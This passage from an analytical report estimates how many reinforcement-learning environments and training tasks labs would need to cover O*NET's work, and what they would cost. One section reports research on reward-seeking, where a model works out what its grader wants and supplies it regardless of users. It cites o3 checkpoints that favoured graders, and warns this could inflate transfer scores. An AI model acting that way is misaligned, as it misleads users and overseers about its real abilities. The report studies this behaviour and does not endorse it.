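Each website has only a few dozen tests, so a five-point difference on Allrecipes is about two tests. The Hugging Face result is stronger, at about six more successes out of 37. Pandya and colleagues rightly treat the experiment as evidence that a shallow simulation can be worse than none, not as a measure of how much depth helps.

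In the lodging simulation, a faulty guest-count control had made many bookings impossible. A model trained there before the repairs scored 16.2%, and one trained after two rounds of repairs to the simulation, its tasks and its graders scored 38.5%. But each model was tested in the version it was trained in, so part of the increase may come from tests that had become possible to pass.

None of this evidence directly compares the depth of environments with their number. The researchers kept the number of simulations fixed when they varied depth, and when they varied the number, more was better. A lab with a limited budget has to choose between ten deep environments and a hundred shallow ones, and nobody has tested that choice at equal cost. The study does support a minimum standard. Environments below it shouldn't count towards coverage of an economy, so suppliers' totals may overstate that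 coverage.

Pandya and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in five of the simulations, using 353 training tasks. The average score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The held-out tasks came from the same five simulations, so the result shows that the simulations work for reinforcement learning, but not that the improvement carries over to other simulations.

### Mechanize's prediction of a sudden change

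Mechanize's founders expect far more transfer than any of these experiments found, once training is large and varied enough. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base this on the history of language models. Before OpenAI's GPT-3, developers usually trained a general model on text and then adjusted it for each job. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do many new jobs after seeing a few examples, often better than the adjusted models. Barnett and colleagues compared reinforcement learning in 2025 to the period before GPT-3, because models practised in a few narrow environments and failed outside them. They predicted that training in thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new work.

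Their estimate of the practice required starts from DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them all without a break. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ computer operations. Barnett and colleagues assumed that a future lab would use 6 × 10²⁶, to match what leading labs spend on training with text:

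6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ / 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

They round this to about 10,000 years of human work, which they consider the right order of magnitude. They assume that future labs will make as many attempts at each problem, and as many passes through the collection, as DeepSeek did. They acknowledge there is little evidence on either number.

The estimate of ten thousand years is how much practice would use up a certain amount of computing. It isn't based on any measurement of how much practice produces broad transfer. It also doesn't determine the number of environments, because ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, which could be divided into 4,650 hours for each of O*NET's task statements or 2.1 million hours for each generalized work activity (GWA).

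Barnett and colleagues suggest that models get much of this practice by rebuilding existing software from a detailed specification, because a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. They expect this to teach models to read instructions carefully and recover from mistakes over long periods. But they doubt this would be enough to automate all work, since a model that writes excellent software may still be poor at management. Ten thousand years of such practice, though varied within software, would therefore cover very little of O*NET's list.

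Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt later in 2025. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he considers the claim that AI companies had used poor environments and that progress would jump once they got good ones. He agrees that better environments would drive a substantial part of future progress. But he thinks they had already driven a good part of the progress since late 2024, so further improvements would only continue the trend. In his view, each advance feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, but together the advances produce a fairly steady trend. He knows of perhaps two in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, and one of them may be the large-scale training on text that led to GPT-3.

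His argument is about the speed of progress, not transfer, so he and Mechanize could both be partly right. Transfer might broaden gradually as labs add environments, without a sudden jump. One reader's comment on the essay suggests a more practical limit. Users disagreed about how good GPT-5 was at programming, and it seemed to do much better in OpenAI's own coding tool than in others, which the commenter took as a sign that OpenAI had trained the model for that tool. This is only an anecdote, but if changing the coding tool makes a noticeable difference, switching from work on budgets to work on blueprints could make a larger one.

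Experiments since then partly support Mechanize's prediction. Training in more varied environments usually helps, and some skills carry over between very different kinds of work. But the experiments don't show a sudden change. Gains on unfamiliar work have mostly been a few percentage points, and in *Agent-World* improvement slows as environments are added.

The experiments are also much too small to refute the prediction. If each of the 365,000 training tasks in Prime Intellect's collection took a person an hour, the collection would amount to about 42 years of continuous work, less than half a percent of Mechanize's estimate. The leading labs may have trained on far more, but they don't publish comparisons that would show how this affected transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of how training in one area affects results in others, also calls for tests with more areas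 and model sizes.

### Strategies that work in every environment

Even if varied training produces broad transfer, the skill that carries over may not be the one the builder wanted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. These include checking one's work, but also reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and providing it, whether or not the user wants it.

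Training in a wider variety of environments favors strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a lab splits 10,000 attempts evenly across its environments. A trick that works only in one spreadsheet program gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten environments, but only about ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 chances in both cases.

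*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion with a deliberately simplified model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the environments were varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more varied the environments had to be, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The essay presents this as a hypothesis about real models.

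The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the variety of their training explains the different results. Testing the prediction would require changing the number of environments, which neither experiment did.

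Reward-seeking could also distort the O*NET test. A model that had learned to guess what graders look for would score higher on held-out statements in the same DWA, in the same GWA and outside that GWA. This would look like broad transfer and seem to justify using few environments, even though the model would be no better at most of the work.

A lab could check the gains found by automatic graders by having experts mark the held-out work without knowing which model produced it, as in GDPval. Each GDPval comparison takes over an hour, so 4,000 would take one person about two years. The lab could instead have experts mark a random sample and see whether they find gains as large as the automatic graders do.

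## How the estimated count and cost change with the unit

One environment per entry gives 18,838, 2,087, 332 or 41 environments, depending on the O*NET level. But one recruiting DWA needed at least five environments, while several task statements could share one. A formula that allows for both has three factors:

environments = units at the chosen level × share in scope × environments needed per unit

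The number of units comes from O*NET and changes little between releases. An older release had 2,072 DWAs, according to *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025). The share in scope is the fraction of units that a lab wants to simulate. For task statements, it is about 56% if the lab leaves out physical work.

The third factor, the number of environments per unit, is the hardest to estimate. It is below one when units share environments and above one when a typical unit needs several. The two recruiting DWAs contain 33 relevant task statements and need about eight environments, which is 0.24 per statement but four per DWA. The whole recruiting IWA needs about ten. The table applies these values to the rest of O*NET, with 56% of units in scope at every level.

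| Level | Units in scope | Environments per unit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 10,600 | 0.24 | 2,500 |
| DWAs | 1,170 | 4 | 4,700 |
| IWAs | 186 | 10 | 1,900 |

The first two rows use the same eight environments, but one estimate is nearly twice the other because the two recruiting DWAs have about 16 statements each, while the average DWA has nine. If someone could measure the third factor, environments per unit, across all of O*NET, every level would give the same total, because regrouping the duties doesn't change the software people use. Assuming one environment per unit sets this factor to one, which can be right for at most one of the four levels.

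Looking at units one at a time also overstates the average when they share environments. Suppose two DWAs need five environments each and share three. The builder needs seven in total, or 3.5 per DWA, but someone who studied either DWA alone would report five.

### The smallest set of environments that covers the work

A better method starts from the environments. For each one a builder might make, list the task statements it covers, then look for the smallest set of environments that together cover every statement. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem. If xⱼ is 1 when the builder makes environment *j* and 0 otherwise, the problem is:

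minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

so that, for every statement, the xⱼ of the environments that cover it add up to at least 1

This made-up example uses six simplified statements and three applications. Both the applicant database and the order system can send messages and book appointments.

| Statement | Mail and calendar | Applicant database | Order system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange interviews | Yes | Yes | |
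| Tell applicants the result | Yes | Yes | |
| Match applicants with vacancies | | Yes | |
| Confirm orders to customers | Yes | | Yes |
| Arrange delivery times | Yes | | Yes |
| Calculate shipping costs | | | Yes |

Counting by statement gives six environments and counting by application gives three. Only two are needed, because the applicant database covers the first three statements and the order system covers the rest.

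One shortcut is to build the application that covers the most statements, then the one that covers the most of what remains, and so on. This doesn't give the minimum here, because a builder would start with mail and calendar, which covers four statements, and would then still need both of the other applications. On a list as long as O*NET's, a builder who uses this shortcut never needs more than about ten times the minimum number of applications, and usually needs far fewer. Finding the exact minimum can take a computer much longer.

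The answer also depends on what "cover" means. In the table, an application covers a job if a worker could do the job in it. A lab that also wanted its model to handle ordinary email would still build the mail program, because many employers' order systems don't send messages.

The method can handle some other complications. A statement such as "Recruit, interview, and select employees" must first be split into three duties, because no single environment would cover all of it. If environments differ in price, the builder can minimize the total price instead of the number of environments. Mercor's rule that five prompts must match a statement would also fit if the builder had to cover each statement five times, though Mercor counts prompts rather than environments.

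The table matching duties to programs is missing. O*NET lists an average of about 34 software products and 20 task statements per occupation, so filling in the table would mean answering more than 600,000 questions of the form "Can a worker do this duty with this program?" A language model could answer them, and people could check a sample.

*BizCompass* (2026), a benchmark of business reasoning, did something similar on a small scale. It collected the O*NET task statements of 126 occupations, removed duplicates, and matched the remaining statements to a short list of representative tasks for analysts, traders and consultants, with 16 combinations of task and role in all. A statement could match several representative tasks but counted only once towards the total. In each role, the large majority of statements matched at least one task on the list.

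This is encouraging for the prospect of covering many duties with a few environments, but the test is lenient because duties that match the same representative task may still need different software. The exercise also measured how much a given list covers and did not search for the shortest list that would provide enough coverage.

### What environments and training tasks cost

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published in January by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the source of the usual price for a simple replica. It reported that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. At that price, a hundred websites cost $2 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Barber and Denain also give $20,000, but they took the figure from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent estimate.

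Replicas of more complex software cost much more. In early 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program, cost around $300,000. No newer price seems to be public. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so replicas may well be cheaper now, though one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written website copies were too buggy to use.

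There is more evidence about the price of training tasks. Several of the same interviewees agreed on $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 in the talk published by Sequoia Capital in mid-2026, and used $2,000 as an example for legal work. Labour is most of the cost. A training task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before the company adds its profit margin.

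Coding tasks are at the top of the price range. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (July 2026) reported that leading labs pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task. They also reported that Mechanize pays its engineers over $400,000 a year and expects only one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 in salary per task. 许's news report on a SemiAnalysis podcast from the same month, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, puts the best coding tasks above $10,000.

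These newer figures describe the most expensive kind of work, so they don't prove that the typical price has risen. A price of $1,000 still seems reasonable for ordinary office work, though it may be low for law and is clearly too low for the best coding tasks.

Prices also depend on whether others may buy the same product. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. A lab that wanted exclusive use of all its training material could therefore pay several times as much as one that bought the same material without exclusivity.

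### What the computing costs

A lab also has to pay for the model's attempts. The founders of Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this at $2,400 per training task. They assumed that each attempt would soon produce about 500,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for the output of Grok 4, a model from xAI. With 64 attempts, one training run costs:

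500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training task

The estimate of $2,400 per training task is based on a forecast of 500,000 tokens per attempt and assumes that a lab would use each task five times in research and production. In August 2025, attempts at demanding tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would put the cost of all five uses at $480.

Erdil and colleagues concluded that a lab that spends $2,400 on computing for a training task shouldn't try to save money by buying a cheap, bad one. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Later prices for coding tasks fit this prediction well, but Foody's $50 tasks don't. Mechanize sells expensive training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

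Ryan Greenblatt came to a lower figure in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He guessed that a hard software task needs 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, for a total of $10 to $1,000. His estimate differs from Mechanize's in the cost of one attempt, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. Mechanize's 320 attempts per task (64 attempts for each of five uses) fall within Greenblatt's range. In the comments on his essay, Greenblatt added that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that customers could easily pay three times what the computing costs the lab.

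He also doubted that labs would spend as much on the average task as on the computing for it. He guessed they would spend about a tenth as much, partly because it is easier to buy more computers quickly than to organize more people to write good tasks. He agreed that some high-quality tasks would be worth thousands of dollars.

A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. The reader expected about 100 rounds of training with 100 attempts in each, or 10,000 attempts in total. But a training program usually moves on to other prompts between rounds, so 10,000 looks more like the number of attempts in a small training run than the number for one task.

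Foody's talk includes an actual training run, in which Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or roughly $280 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The cost per task is within Greenblatt's range and not far below Mechanize's $480 for a single run. Five such runs would cost about $1,400 per task, and a larger model would presumably cost more.

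Greenblatt also worked out how many environments a lab could buy for $1 billion. What he calls an environment is roughly one training task. The last column shows how many environments each of O*NET's 18,838 task statements would get if the total were divided evenly.

| Price of each | Number for $1 billion | Number per task statement |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 531 |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 53 |
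| $10,000 | 100,000 | 5 |

The lowest price would cover about an hour of a software engineer's time. Greenblatt expects builders to produce many similar items in one batch, so they could still put a lot of work into what the items share.

### Two illustrations

The following two calculations illustrate how the choice of unit affects the total cost, and are not forecasts. Both assume $20,000 per environment, $1,000 per training task, and one environment per unit. They include all of O*NET's work and exclude computing costs.

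In the first case, each environment costs $20,000 and comes with 100 training tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $120,000.

In the second case, every task statement gets 100 training tasks, regardless of how the builder groups them into environments. The number of environments changes with the level, but the total is always 1,883,800 training tasks, which cost $1.88 billion.

| Unit | Environments | Training tasks, first case | Total, first case | Total, second case |
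|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWA | 41 | 4,100 | $4.9 million | $1.88 billion |
| IWA | 332 | 33,200 | $39.8 million | $1.89 billion |
| DWA | 2,087 | 208,700 | $250 million | $1.93 billion |
| Task statement | 18,838 | 1,883,800 | $2.26 billion | $2.26 billion |

The largest total is about 460 times the smallest in the first case, and only 1.2 times the smallest in the second.

The difference comes from the number of training tasks. In the first case, with 100 training tasks per environment, a lab that switches from task statements to GWAs also cuts its training tasks from 1.9 million to 4,100, or about one for every 4.6 statements. Most duties would then have no training task. The switch is acceptable only if 100 training tasks can teach a model a whole GWA as well as they would teach it a single duty. Anyone who multiplies a price per environment by 41 or 332 is assuming that training on some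 duties transfers very well to the others. Five-sixths of the apparent saving comes from buying fewer training tasks, and the rest from building fewer environments.

The second case assumes the opposite, that practice at one duty never reduces the practice needed for another. The transfer experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic. If 100 training tasks were enough for each DWA, a lab would need 208,700 tasks, which would cost $209 million regardless of the number of environments. Building 3,300 environments, a very rough figure from the recruiting IWA, would add $66 million. Transfer within DWAs would therefore reduce the second case's total by more than $1.6 billion, far more than a lab could save by building fewer environments.

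The first case also assumes that a broad environment costs no more than a narrow one, but $20,000 seems too low for an environment that covers all of "Getting Information". If each GWA needed 80 sets of tools and data at $20,000 a set, the 41 environments and their training tasks would cost about $70 million instead of $4.9 million. The 460-fold difference would shrink to about 32-fold. The same change would add only about 3% to the lowest total in the second case.

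According to 许's report, the frontier labs' combined budgets for reinforcement learning data this year are well over $10 billion, more than four times the largest total in the table. If that is right, either the illustrations underestimate the cost or labs are spending most of the money on covering a few kinds of work in depth. Both are plausible, given the prices of coding tasks and the labs' strong demand for them.

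### When the choice of unit matters

Different prices would change the totals in the first case but not the ratio between them, because each total is the number of environments times the same amount. In the second case, the ratio of the largest total to the smallest is approximately:

ratio ≈ 1 + p / (k × q)

Here *p* is the price of an environment, *k* is the number of training tasks per statement, and *q* is the price of a training task. With the prices above, the approximate ratio is 1 + 20,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 1.2. The approximation ignores the cost of the 41 environments, which matters only when environments are expensive compared with training tasks. The table gives exact ratios.

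| Training tasks per statement | $20,000 environment, $1,000 task | $20,000 environment, $200 task | $300,000 environment, $1,000 task | $300,000 environment, $200 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 29 | 114 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The choice of unit at most doubles the total cost if the training tasks for one statement cost at least as much as one environment. At $1,000 per training task, 20 tasks cost as much as a website replica, and 300 cost as much as a replica of a product like Slack. The further the number of tasks per statement falls below these thresholds, the more wasteful building a separate environment for each statement becomes.

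The top right corner is an extreme case, because nobody would pay for 18,838 replicas as complex as Slack and then write ten cheap training tasks for each. But the $300,000 columns show that sharing replicas across duties matters a lot for complicated software. A hospital records system is probably closer to Slack than to a simple website, so a builder would want to use one copy for as many duties as possible.

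Several factors push the ratio towards one. With a $20,000 environment and 100 training tasks per statement, the ratio would be 1.04 at the $5,000 that labs pay for each coding task. Code repositories are also relatively cheap to set up, so the number of environments is an especially poor guide to the cost of training a model to program. Replicas also last longer than training tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe replicas as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models. If a lab had to replace its training tasks twice as its model improved, it would buy 300 per statement, and the ratio would fall to 1.07.

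Computing costs have the same effect because they depend on the number of training tasks. Adding Mechanize's $2,400 per task would raise the second case's totals to between $6.4 billion and $6.8 billion, a ratio of 1.06. Greenblatt's range would add between $19 million and $1.9 billion. Exclusive contracts would raise every total, but they would not change the ratio if they raised both prices by the same factor.

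Excluding work that fails Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's physical test would lower the totals in every row in both cases, by about 44% if the same share dropped out at every level. Differences between firms would raise them, because two employers can use different software, records and rules for the same duty.

### How long it would take

Finding people to write 1.88 million training tasks, or 100 for each task statement, may be harder than paying them. Some labs might buy 50,000 training tasks a month from Mercor. At that rate, one lab would need just over three years to buy them all, assuming that Mercor could find experts in every occupation.

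Difficult tasks would take longer. Kan and colleagues report that Meta has about 3,000 engineers assigned full-time to making training tasks and environments. If each of them produced one good task a week, as Mechanize expects of its own staff, they would need 12 years to build the collection. Each task would still have to represent about 47 hours of human work for the collection to reach the 10,000 years of practice that Mechanize's founders have in mind.
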